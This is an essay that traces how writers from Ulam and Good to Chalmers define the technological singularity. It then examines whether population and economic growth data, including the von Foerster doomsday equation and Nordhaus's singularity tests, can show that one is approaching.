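# Defining the Singularity and judging what counts as a fundamental breakthrough in AI

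## What do people mean by the Singularity?

The technological singularity, usually called "the Singularity", is a break in human history that some writers expect technology to cause, in most versions through machines more intelligent than people. The idea emerged in the mid-twentieth century and got its present name in the 1980s. Mathematicians, computer scientists, science-fiction writers and a few philosophers have defended it, while critics have dismissed it as speculation, pseudo-science or religion. The dispute is harder to follow because the word covers several different events, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

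A few terms recur in all versions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, though definitions differ on how much of the range and how well. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Many people expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes better AI, which then does that research better. If this process is fast and keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, contrasts a quick, sudden "hard" takeoff with a gradual "soft" one, and adds that a takeoff can be continuous and still become very fast in the end. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training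 or running an AI system. The name "Singularity" comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity in an equation becomes infinite or undefined, as 1/x does at x = 0.

### From an obituary to a date in 2045

In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Danaylov (2012), in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*, and other writers present Ulam's sentence as a direct quotation from von Neumann, but Ulam did not put it in quotation marks or say which of them chose the word "singularity". The passage does not mention intelligent machines.

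In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century. He was hopeful but considered the work urgent, because he believed human survival depended on building the machine early.

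Vernor Vinge, a mathematics teacher and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to machines more intelligent than people in a 1983 article for the magazine *Omni*. He compared the coming transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Ten years later, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued at length that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, by any of four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces that join people closely to computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Once such entities drove progress, it would speed up and include the creation of still more intelligent entities. Vinge compared this to evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on live animals, whereas people test them in their heads, thousands of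 times faster, and faster minds would outpace people in the same way.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. If his prediction failed, he expected hardware performance to begin levelling off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. He also quoted Good's claim that the machine is the last invention people need to make, including the condition, which most later quotations omit, that it be docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and argued that it would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

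The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and changed its meaning. In the passage that Danaylov reproduces, Kurzweil describes the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it irreversibly transforms human life. Superhuman machines play a part, but the main cause is what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. As Sandberg (2009) summarises it in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so progress grows exponentially, and successful technologies attract more resources, so the exponential rate itself rises. Any single method eventually exhausts its potential, and a new one must take over for the curve to continue. According to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 collection of essays by Eden, Moor and colleagues,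 Kurzweil extended such curves to a date around 2045.

### Three schools

By 2007, the term "Singularity" had acquired several meanings. That year, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three schools of thought in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. Each school has a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

Kurzweil's school, *accelerating change*, holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so people who expect about as much change as they have already lived through underestimate what is coming. The strong form of this view adds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

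Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of the *event horizon* view of the Singularity. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and human brains have produced every advance. The core claim is that technology will soon improve on the human brain, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do without being equally intelligent, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable.

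Good proposed the *intelligence explosion*, and it is also the view Yudkowsky holds. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits. If each improvement set off only 0.9 others on average, an initial advance would lead to about nine more and then the process would die out.

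The core claims are compatible and even support one another, but the strong claims cannot all be true. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030, according to the philosopher David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), and the Singularity around 2045. His curve therefore covers about fifteen years in which machines are already as intelligent as people, and some are presumably more intelligent. If the strong event-horizon claim is right, nobody can predict that part of the curve. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, that part of the curve is far too flat, because the researchers no longer think at human speed. Yudkowsky makes the same point using a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The strong event-horizon and intelligence-explosion claims also conflict with each other, because anyone who holds that superhuman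 minds will improve themselves up to the limits of physics has predicted a good deal about what those minds will do.

The schools can be combined in only one way, by using a smooth curve to predict when the horizon arrives but not extending it past that date. Vinge did this when he used hardware trends to place the horizon between 2005 and 2030. He doesn't fit neatly into the school to which Yudkowsky assigned him, however. In one place he calls superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, and in another he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway", which is Good's intelligence explosion. Danaylov puts him in both schools equally, which seems more accurate.

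### Unpredictable by whom, and in what respect?

The strong event-horizon claim is doubtful even on its own. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, arguing that to know where it would move, you would have to play as well as it does. That is true of individual moves, but a mediocre player who watches Deep Blue play another mediocre player knows that Deep Blue will win, because it is so strong. People can be confident of the result without knowing any of the steps, as long as they know what the stronger side is trying to achieve. With a superintelligence they may well not know that, but then the outcome would be unpredictable because they didn't know its goals, not simply because it was smarter than they are.

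Vinge's contemporaries questioned him about this. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week email discussion followed. Finney (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, accepted that people might be like ants compared with later minds, but argued that ants successfully predict some of what people do. Earlier that summer, Damien Sullivan had raised a more technical objection in a message that Hanson (1998) quotes and supports in *Incomprehensible Minds*. The usual case for machine intelligence relies on the Church–Turing thesis, roughly that one simple kind of machine can carry out every step-by-step procedure. Someone who uses the thesis to show that computers can think should not then imagine thoughts that lie beyond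 computation. Sullivan is right about what is possible in principle, since a person with pencil and paper could follow any program. But this is less reassuring than it seems, because doing so could take a few million years.

Vinge's own essay is the best evidence against the absolute version, because in it he forecasts that the post-Singularity world will have networks of extremely high bandwidth and minds that copy and merge parts of themselves. In the reply that Hanson posted as *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), Vinge made a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would yield progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that he enjoyed speculating about what came after.

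That milder claim is coherent, but it is a comparison, so it needs an observer and a baseline. A reader in 1993, a reader in the year before the event and a reader who can consult a capable AI cannot all foresee the same things. The baseline matters because the distant future has always been hard to predict. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, observed that most thoughtful people would admit they cannot picture what a billion more years of technology might bring. Vinge's claim was radical because of its timing, with superhuman AI a few decades off and a transformation within a few years of that. On this reading, the event horizon is a sharp drop in how far ahead informed people can forecast. Researchers could measure that drop if enough people had written down forecasts beforehand, but they could not give it a single date, because the limit depends on who is forecasting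 and when. A forecaster in 2029, for example, will be able to predict things about 2035 that Vinge could not.

### Sharper definitions

Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted nine meanings in the literature. Three are accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion. The other six are technology that speeds up its own development, the mere emergence of superintelligence, a transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, an inflexion point at which growth starts to slow, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. Few people, if any, think infinite progress is plausible. The idea comes from equations of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with size. Sandberg also distinguishes a local singularity, in which one system or small group gets far ahead of the rest, from a global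 one, in which the whole economy advances together.

The models behind these meanings also differ. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows at a steady rate, a + bt, from a very low start. People barely notice differences among machines much duller than themselves, so the machines seem stuck for years, then shock everyone by crossing the narrow human range and continuing to improve. In the inflexion-point model, by contrast, the growth rate changes. Knowledge X grows according to X′ = r(K − X)X, where K is everything there is to know. The Singularity is the moment when growth is fastest, which occurs when X reaches half of K, and progress slows afterwards.

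Chalmers narrowed the word to what he calls its core sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity. He separates this from a loose sense, in which ever more rapid technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which they do go to infinity. For example, if machines double computing speed every two years of their own working time, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. Physics rules this out. To examine the intelligence explosion, Chalmers defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

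The argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after; and if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a much slower schedule than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop.

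Chalmers gives two arguments that there will be AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Whether AI can then be improved into AI+ depends on the method used to create it. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to make it produce more. Brain emulation has a similar limit, since improving the emulation only makes it more faithful to the original brain. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, and Chalmers expects that AI will either come from such a method or help people find one.

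The argument is most likely to fail at the step to AI++. This step needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its maker, intelligence reaches more than 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it never rises more than about 21% above that level. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are the most serious structural obstacle, but he doubts they will prevail, because small differences in ability among humans already lead to large differences in what they design. He also admits that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured, since for nearly any measure on which it succeeds there is another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which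 it fails.

So Chalmers offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on intelligence. Take any capacity G, such as programming ability, where having more of it plausibly brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems that have it. Unless something prevents it, G will explode, and so will any other capacity H that rises with it. It is an empirical question whether the capacity to do science rises with programming ability, or, less plausibly, whether happiness does. This version is much more useful to anyone who wants to observe a singularity, because models of AI research are often built to estimate feedback in a specific skill. It also shows that an explosion might not matter if G were a narrow ability and no other capacities rose with it. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people, or the machines themselves, might not want to continue.

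The futurist David Wood tried to combine the other definitions into one. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it as an unprecedented discontinuity in human history, triggered by the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans, that lasts at most perhaps a decade once under way and has outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. Wood requires all four elements, so a rise of superintelligence over thirty years would not count, however complete. The definition also seems inconsistent with Wood's opening sentence, which equates the Singularity with the creation of AGI.

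Wood defends the fourth element with the example of a bomb on a random radioactive trigger. Nobody can predict when it will go off, but everybody can predict that the result will be devastating. The example doesn't fit the definition, which requires an outcome that nobody can foresee. Wood's addition to the example supports him better. After such an attack, one could be sure of an anguished public debate and still have no idea what legislators would do. But even this outcome is only partly unpredictable, and a usable definition would have to specify which part must be unpredictable.

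### Events, periods and dates

An operational definition states which observation would settle whether an event has happened. Few of the writers above set out to provide one, so several entries in the table's third column are reconstructions from what they wrote.

| Definition | What is supposed to change | What an observer would see | Date or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulam on von Neumann | The mode of human life | Familiar human affairs no longer continue; no particular sign to look for | A point that history approaches, undated |
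| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | The pace of technology, then human biology | Measures of technology stay on or above an exponential curve for decades | A period, around 2045 |
| Vinge | Who drives progress | A machine, network or enhanced human that outthinks people, then much faster progress | An event, between 2005 and 2030 |
| Event horizon, strong claim | The ability to predict | At best, a collapse in the accuracy of recorded forecasts | A boundary that moves with the observer |
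| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Who designs the next machine | Machines design better machines, which do the same in turn | A process with a beginning; Good expected the first machine before 2001 |
| Chalmers | Machine intelligence, from human level to AI++ | A series of systems, each of which creates a significantly more capable one | A duration: decades for each step after AI |
| Inflexion point, in Sandberg's list | The direction of acceleration | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow | A single date, visible only afterwards |
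| Transpolitica (Wood) | The whole course of human history | AIs that surpass people across the board, then upheaval | A decade at most; start not predictable |

Of the definitions in the table, the inflexion point is the easiest to make exact, once someone has chosen a quantity to plot, but it matters least. Yudkowsky complained that this definition comes with no argument, since nothing follows from growth being at its fastest. The definitions people care about are harder to make exact because they combine something observable, such as machines that design their successors, with a judgement about its importance, such as "unprecedented" or "superhuman". Two careful observers might agree on the observation and argue for years about the judgement. This mixture also lets some people claim that the Singularity has already begun.

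### Whether to keep the word

Sandberg notes that some critics would rather drop the term altogether. A mathematical singularity is a good reason to abandon a model, since the model gives no answer there, but scientists abandon models for many other reasons, such as finding a better one or discovering a serious error in the old one. The mathematical term is therefore far too strong if the Singularity is only the point at which "our old models must be discarded", in Vinge's phrase. Definitions that speak of technology escaping human control are also problematic, because individuals have never had much control over the societies that produce technology, so it is hard to find a moment at which control ends. But technology still depends on people, and if everyone vanished tomorrow, data centres would eventually break down. A critic might therefore replace the Singularity with the moment at which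 technology could maintain and improve itself without people, a condition one can at least imagine checking.

Sandberg warns that readers who assume a technological singularity must involve an infinite quantity dismiss the whole subject as unphysical, and overlook the versions that don't. Eden and colleagues concede that writers disagree about the Singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, and even about whether it is an event or a period, and that this casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent. They answer that all the accounts share acceleration and discontinuity, and they treat the two together as necessary and sufficient for a work to count as dealing with a singularity hypothesis. This test leaves out some versions. Sandberg's linear takeover has no acceleration, and the inflexion point lies on a smooth curve, so it has no discontinuity. Still, most of the literature passes,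 and a word can usefully refer to a family of hypotheses without singling one out. But when someone gives a date or a probability for "the Singularity", readers can't tell which hypothesis it applies to. Researchers who work on aligning AI with human aims have largely solved this problem by using other terms. According to AISafety.info, they now seldom speak of the Singularity, and the site defines the intelligence explosion and the hard and soft takeoff separately.

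## Can growth figures tell us whether a singularity is coming?

One of the nine meanings on Sandberg's list, growth so fast that something becomes infinite at a finite date, is exact enough to write as an equation. Three researchers fitted such an equation to world population and published the date it gave. That date passed in November 2026, so researchers can now trace from start to finish how the forecast went wrong. Economists have since dropped the requirement that growth become infinite. They ask whether it is about to become several times faster than ever before, which they can check against official statistics.

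### Why hyperbolic growth has an end date

Let N be the size of something that grows, such as a population or an economy, and let dN/dt be the amount it gains per year. In exponential growth the gain is a fixed fraction r of the current size:

dN/dt = rN

The growth rate is then the same at every size, and so is the doubling time, about 35 years at 2% a year. N becomes enormous but is finite at every date. An exponential curve has no "knee" where it turns from flat to steep, although popular accounts often mention one. Waiting s years multiplies N by e^(rs) whatever the starting date, so any two stretches of the same length look identical after rescaling the vertical axis. The position of the bend on a printed chart depends on where the axis ends.

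Hyperbolic growth adds a feedback from size to growth rate:

dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with a and k above 0

The growth rate is now aN^k, which rises as N rises. To solve the equation, divide both sides by N^(1+k). The left side is then the rate of change of −N^(−k)/k, and the right side is the constant a. So N^(−k) falls by the same amount, ak, every year. A positive number that falls by a fixed amount each year reaches zero at a definite time. Call that time T, and the solution is

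N^(−k) = ak(T − t)

At t = T the left side is zero, so N is infinite. The equation doesn't apply to any later date.

When k = 1, the easiest case to picture, the growth rate is 1/(T − t), so the time left is one divided by the current growth rate, or fifty years at 2% and twenty-five at 4%. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, as with Chalmers's machines, whose infinitely many doublings fit into four years. For other values of k, the time left is 1/k times as long. At 2% growth and k = 0.1 it is five hundred years, so even weak feedback eventually leads to infinity, and a small error in k can move the date by generations.

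One can tell exponential from hyperbolic growth by plotting the growth rate against size. The line is flat if growth is exponential and rises if it is hyperbolic. The two can be hard to distinguish over a short period with noisy data, so people who fit hyperbolic curves like to use thousands of years of history.

### The doomsday equation

Demographers in 1960 generally assumed that crowding eventually slows a population's growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, assumed the reverse for humans. People communicate, so they can act as a single player in a game against nature, and the more of them there are, the better they become at averting hazards and producing what they need. The growth rate should therefore rise with population. They fitted this idea to twenty-four published estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

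N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to k = 1.01, almost exactly the simple case above.

| Year | Population from the equation | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 8% too low |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 5% too low |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 times too high |

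The exact day, Friday 13 November 2026, was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gives the date an error of five and a half years either way. The fitted date, 2026.87, does fall in mid-November, but the error gives a range from spring 2021 to spring 2032. Although that range has not yet ended, the forecast is already wrong. Even with T at its latest value and the other numbers unchanged, the equation gives 33 billion people for late 2026, about four times the real figure. Von Foerster did not expect the population to become literally infinite. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, he used the equation as an attention-getting illustration.

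The curve predicted world population well for three decades. Stuart Umpleby, who followed the forecast for years, published a letter in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found that population was still slightly ahead of the forecast at the halfway point in 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast began to lose accuracy around 1993, and the curve and the real population do cross at about that time.

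But the forecast had failed long before that. In the equation, population grows by 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. Real growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.8% by 1990 and 1% by 2020. Anyone who tracked the growth rate could have seen by the late 1970s that the feedback had stopped working. Total population stayed close to the curve for another fifteen years or so because it is the sum of all earlier growth and had started out above the curve. The level of an economic series can likewise keep matching a theory well after the mechanism behind the theory has stopped working.

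*End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation, attributes the end of the feedback to limits on resources, which the equation left out. Cohen instead says that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Cohen is more likely to be right, since birth rates fell in countries that were getting richer and better fed. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, also argue that the planet's carrying capacity has not restrained population since the Industrial Revolution, and suggest that wider education may have caused the slowdown.

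### Other curves, other dates

Zaccone and Trachenko, both physicists, borrow an equation from the study of glass:

dy/dt = (y/τ) exp(Ky)

Here y is population, τ sets the timescale and K sets the feedback. If K is zero, growth is exponential. For small values of Ky, a negative K gives the S-shaped curve of a population that levels off, and a positive K gives the doomsday equation. In a fit to population since the Neolithic, K switches from 0.072 to −0.032 around 1970. If K had not switched, the population in the equation would reach infinity as early as 2053.

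They also fit the same decades, from 1929 to 1978, with a "compressed exponential", a curve that rises faster than an exponential but always remains finite. The two curves are nearly the same over the period for which data exist, but only one has a singularity, in 2053. The singularity therefore comes from the choice of formula, and fifty years of good data did not settle which formula was right. Their own equation can't warn of a singularity either, because nothing in it determines when K will change sign. *End of the world in 2026?* similarly shows that a curve with doomsday moved to about 2100 and the exponent adjusted to 1.17 still looks reasonable to the eye.

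The economist David Roodman made the most careful attempt of this kind in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He fitted a model to twelve thousand years of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, and included randomness so that it would produce a range of outcomes instead of a single line. The model's central path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a literal forecast. Two good objections apply to relying on the date. The model ignores the tendency of slow periods to follow one another, and growth had been slow by the model's standards for about forty years. Also, if population growth drove most of the historical acceleration, falling birth rates have removed the cause.

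Alexander (2019), in *1960*, expands the second objection into a history. For most of the past, more people meant more ideas, and more ideas meant food for more people. That loop produced the hyperbola. It broke around 1960 because richer people stopped having more children, and in Alexander's phrase the singularity was "cancelled". Industrial machinery partly made up for the missing workers, but it couldn't turn wealth into researchers. AI might, since money buys computers, computers could do research, and research yields more money. Alexander's account explains why the 1960 forecast failed and suggests when a similar one could succeed, but it gives no date, and nothing in the population record shows that the loop will close again. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* concludes, with about the right confidence, that economics offers no good reason to rule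 out AI that transforms growth this century, and that a plausible line of economic theory gives reason to expect explosive growth if AI becomes capable enough.

An infinity in a model therefore shows that at least one of its assumptions must fail before the date T, but not which one. For population, the assumption that failed was about family size, and the result was a gentle slowdown. The same mathematics would also have been compatible with famine, or with a new kind of growth that the equation could not describe. A good hyperbolic fit does support a claim about the past, that growth increased more than proportionally with size over the period studied.

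### An economic singularity without the infinity

Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asks what would have to be true of an economy for information technology to set off runaway growth. Nordhaus, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018, builds the argument on a standard growth model with two inputs. One is labour, L, which grows slowly or not at all. The other is information capital, K, meaning computers, software and the like. Each unit of capital does A units of work, and A rises at a constant, rapid rate. Households save a fixed fraction s of output, which becomes new capital. If g stands for the growth rate of whatever follows it, output Y grows at

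g(Y) = α[g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α)g(L)

The weight α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, AK, rises by 1%. In competitive markets it equals capital's share of national income.

The outcome depends on how α changes as information capital becomes cheaper. That change depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another. With an elasticity of 2, for example, firms use 2% more capital per worker when capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour.

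If the elasticity is exactly 1, the extra quantity cancels the lower price, and income shares stay constant. With α at one third, A rising 10% a year and a constant workforce, growth settles at 5% a year. If the elasticity is below 1, capital becomes so cheap that its share of income falls towards zero. Labour is then the bottleneck, and growth per person also falls towards zero, however good the computers are. If the elasticity is above 1, capital's share rises towards 100%. Information capital eventually makes nearly everything, including more information capital, and because each unit also keeps improving, growth speeds up without limit. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite.

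Even in this last case, nothing becomes infinite at a finite date. Output in the limit is proportional to AK, so capital grows at a rate proportional to A, and the growth rate rises exponentially. Because there is no date at which output becomes infinite, Nordhaus uses a threshold and puts the singularity at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year.

In Nordhaus's simulation, labour is constant, A rises 10% a year and the elasticity is 1.25. For decades, little seems to change except that capital's share of income steadily rises. Growth becomes visibly faster once that share passes 80%, and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are growing 200% a year because total income is so large, even though labour's share of it is tiny. Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model* that innovation never speeds up in the simulation, since A grows 10% a year throughout.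 An economic singularity of this kind could therefore arrive without an intelligence explosion, because steadily improving machines could replace labour everywhere.

Nordhaus also considers whether demand could lead to a singularity, with consumers spending an ever larger share of their income on the products that improve fastest. In the US data, the sectors with the steepest price falls have instead lost a little of their share of spending, which lowers annual growth by about a tenth of a percentage point.

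### Six tests

Nordhaus used the model to derive six signs to look for in US statistics. He first circulated them in 2015, and the numbers below are based on data ending in 2014 or 2015.

The first is the elasticity. Estimates for capital and labour in general are close to 1, and economists can't reliably say whether it is above or below 1. For information capital and other inputs it seems to be above 1, although for computing equipment it may have been lower since 2000. Nordhaus therefore calls the result ambiguous, which is a problem because everything else depends on this number. Quiggin (2026), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, finds the same difficulty on the demand side. For decades, demand for computation has risen about as fast as its price has fallen, so information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy. If demand were slightly more responsive, AI could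 take over the economy. If it were slightly less responsive, AI would transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others alone. In November 2026 Quiggin thought the second outcome a bit more plausible.

The second test, which looks at productivity growth, gave a clearly negative result. Economists use total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital, as a rough measure of efficiency. Its growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014.

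The third test is whether capital's share of income is rising, which the model requires. The share rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000, but at that pace it would not reach 80% until about 2100, give or take twenty years. Housing or measurement errors may also account for part of the rise. The fourth test is whether the ratio of capital to output is rising at an accelerating rate, but Nordhaus found that it had been falling slowly since 1960. The fifth is whether information capital makes up a growing share of all capital. It did, because of software and other intellectual property, but on past trends it would take more than a century to dominate.

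The sixth test examines whether official statistics are missing a surge in productivity. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had argued that they were missing one in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus accepted that official figures understate some improvements, such as those in mobile phones. But most information technology is an input to other industries. If it had improved much more than recorded, the firms using it would appear to produce more without using more inputs, and measured productivity outside the technology sector would have jumped, which it had not.

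Two of the six tests were weakly positive, three were negative and one was ambiguous. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near", but that the tests could provide early warning. The negative results deserve more weight than the hundred-year estimates, because a straight-line projection assumes that capital's share will keep rising at its 2000 to 2015 pace. AI did very little of the economy's work in those years, and the dispute is over whether it will change that pace.

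### Where the tests stand in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), a set of twelve US indicators updated monthly, keeps three of the six tests. The lab dropped the elasticity because nobody can estimate it promptly and consistently, and hidden productivity because no regular data exist. It dropped the capital-output ratio because in theory it could move either way. Machines might accumulate before they produce much, which would raise the ratio, but later each machine would produce more and more, which would lower it. Nordhaus's own equations support this decision, since in the limit output per unit of ordinary capital rises forever.

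The lab replaced them with the growth of output and of labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use, electricity generation, and two measures of the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital rather than workers across its whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% for an industry, machines would be making the machines that make its products, with no paid human work at any stage.

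| Indicator | Evidence of transformation, 1 July 2026 | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral | – |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral | Negative |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral | Negative |
| Real interest rates | Mild | – |
| Capital's share of income | Strong | Positive |
| Capital's share down the supply chain, electronics | Neutral | – |
| Capital's share down the supply chain, highest industry | Neutral | – |
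| Computing equipment as a share of all equipment | Mild | Positive, for information capital as a whole |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild | As above |
| Software and R&D as a share of private fixed assets | Strong | As above |
| Primary energy consumption | Neutral | – |
| Electricity generation | Mild | – |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now rates six series neutral, four mild and two strong, and sees "no decisive evidence of transformation". In May, according to its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the count was seven neutral, three mild and two strong. The change was in real interest rates, which the lab rated neutral in the tracker's first version and now rates mild.

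A series that has climbed steadily for decades can earn a "strong" rating just by continuing to climb. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, usually from 1997. It then simulates the years since as if the series had stopped trending in 2010 and only fluctuated around that year's level. A recent value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. The lab notes that each of the two strong indicators "continues its historical upward trend". It chose this method because it regards a persistent trend as evidence. That is fair for Nordhaus's model, in which capital's share rises for decades before anything dramatic happens, but it means that neither result shows a break since modern AI arrived. The threshold for "mild" is also low, since a series without any trend would cross it by chance one time in five, or between two and three times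 in a set of twelve. Computing equipment, one of the mild cases, has only regained the share it had in the early 2000s, and no economic singularity followed then.

The more telling indicators haven't moved. Productivity growth has not broken from recent levels. Capital's share down the supply chain is flat or slightly falling in electronics, the industry where one would first expect machines to make machines.

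Even if output growth did pick up, the cause might only be data-centre construction. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside turns out to be useful. The Federal Reserve (2026) therefore proposed public indicators to separate investment-led growth from effects that transform the wider economy. Productivity is a better guide to those wider effects, so the tracker's neutral productivity results would be stronger evidence than a few good quarters of GDP.

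The current growth rate is also a poor basis for predicting the date of a singularity. If we assumed hyperbolic growth with k = 1, a single year at 4% instead of 2% would bring the predicted date of infinite growth 25 years closer.

### Do the figures arrive too late?

Critics of such tests say that economic statistics lag behind technology, so they could confirm a singularity only after it had begun. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects the productivity data to show the boom once companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. Steam and electricity also took decades to raise productivity much. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports a stronger view from the economist Michael Spence, who thinks that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. Spence's view is harder to test,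 since flat figures would be compatible with almost anything. Nordhaus's sixth test partly addresses this problem, because large hidden gains should appear as productivity in the industries that buy the technology, but it doesn't cover benefits that consumers get for free.

How much the lag matters depends on how one defines the singularity. If it means economic growth above 20% a year, GDP measures it directly and lags only by the few months statisticians need to compile the figures. If it means an intelligence explosion, GDP growth is at best a distant consequence, because AI could start to design its successors inside a few companies while the rest of the economy carried on as before.

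A simple calculation gives an idea of the delay. Suppose that an AI sector makes up 1% of the economy and doubles its output every year at constant prices, while everything else grows by 2%. Total growth is 3.0% in the first year, 3.9% in the second and 5.7% in the third. The first two figures would look like an ordinary boom, but the third would be hard to explain that way. Growth passes Nordhaus's threshold of 20% in the sixth year. If the sector started at a tenth of that size, each stage would come a little over three years later. On these assumptions, the process would show up in the statistics late, but still some years before growth crossed the threshold. That might be long enough to change tax policy, but the statistics would be little use to anyone who wanted to act before the process started.

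The assumption of constant prices is generous, though. If AI's output becomes very cheap and people don't want proportionately more of it, its share of the economy can stay small while its abilities grow rapidly. Moll and Imas (2026) defend a similar position in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. If they are right, growth could remain unremarkable throughout an intelligence explosion, so unremarkable growth figures would not be evidence against one. Small effects would be even harder to detect. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030, well within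 the normal variation from year to year.

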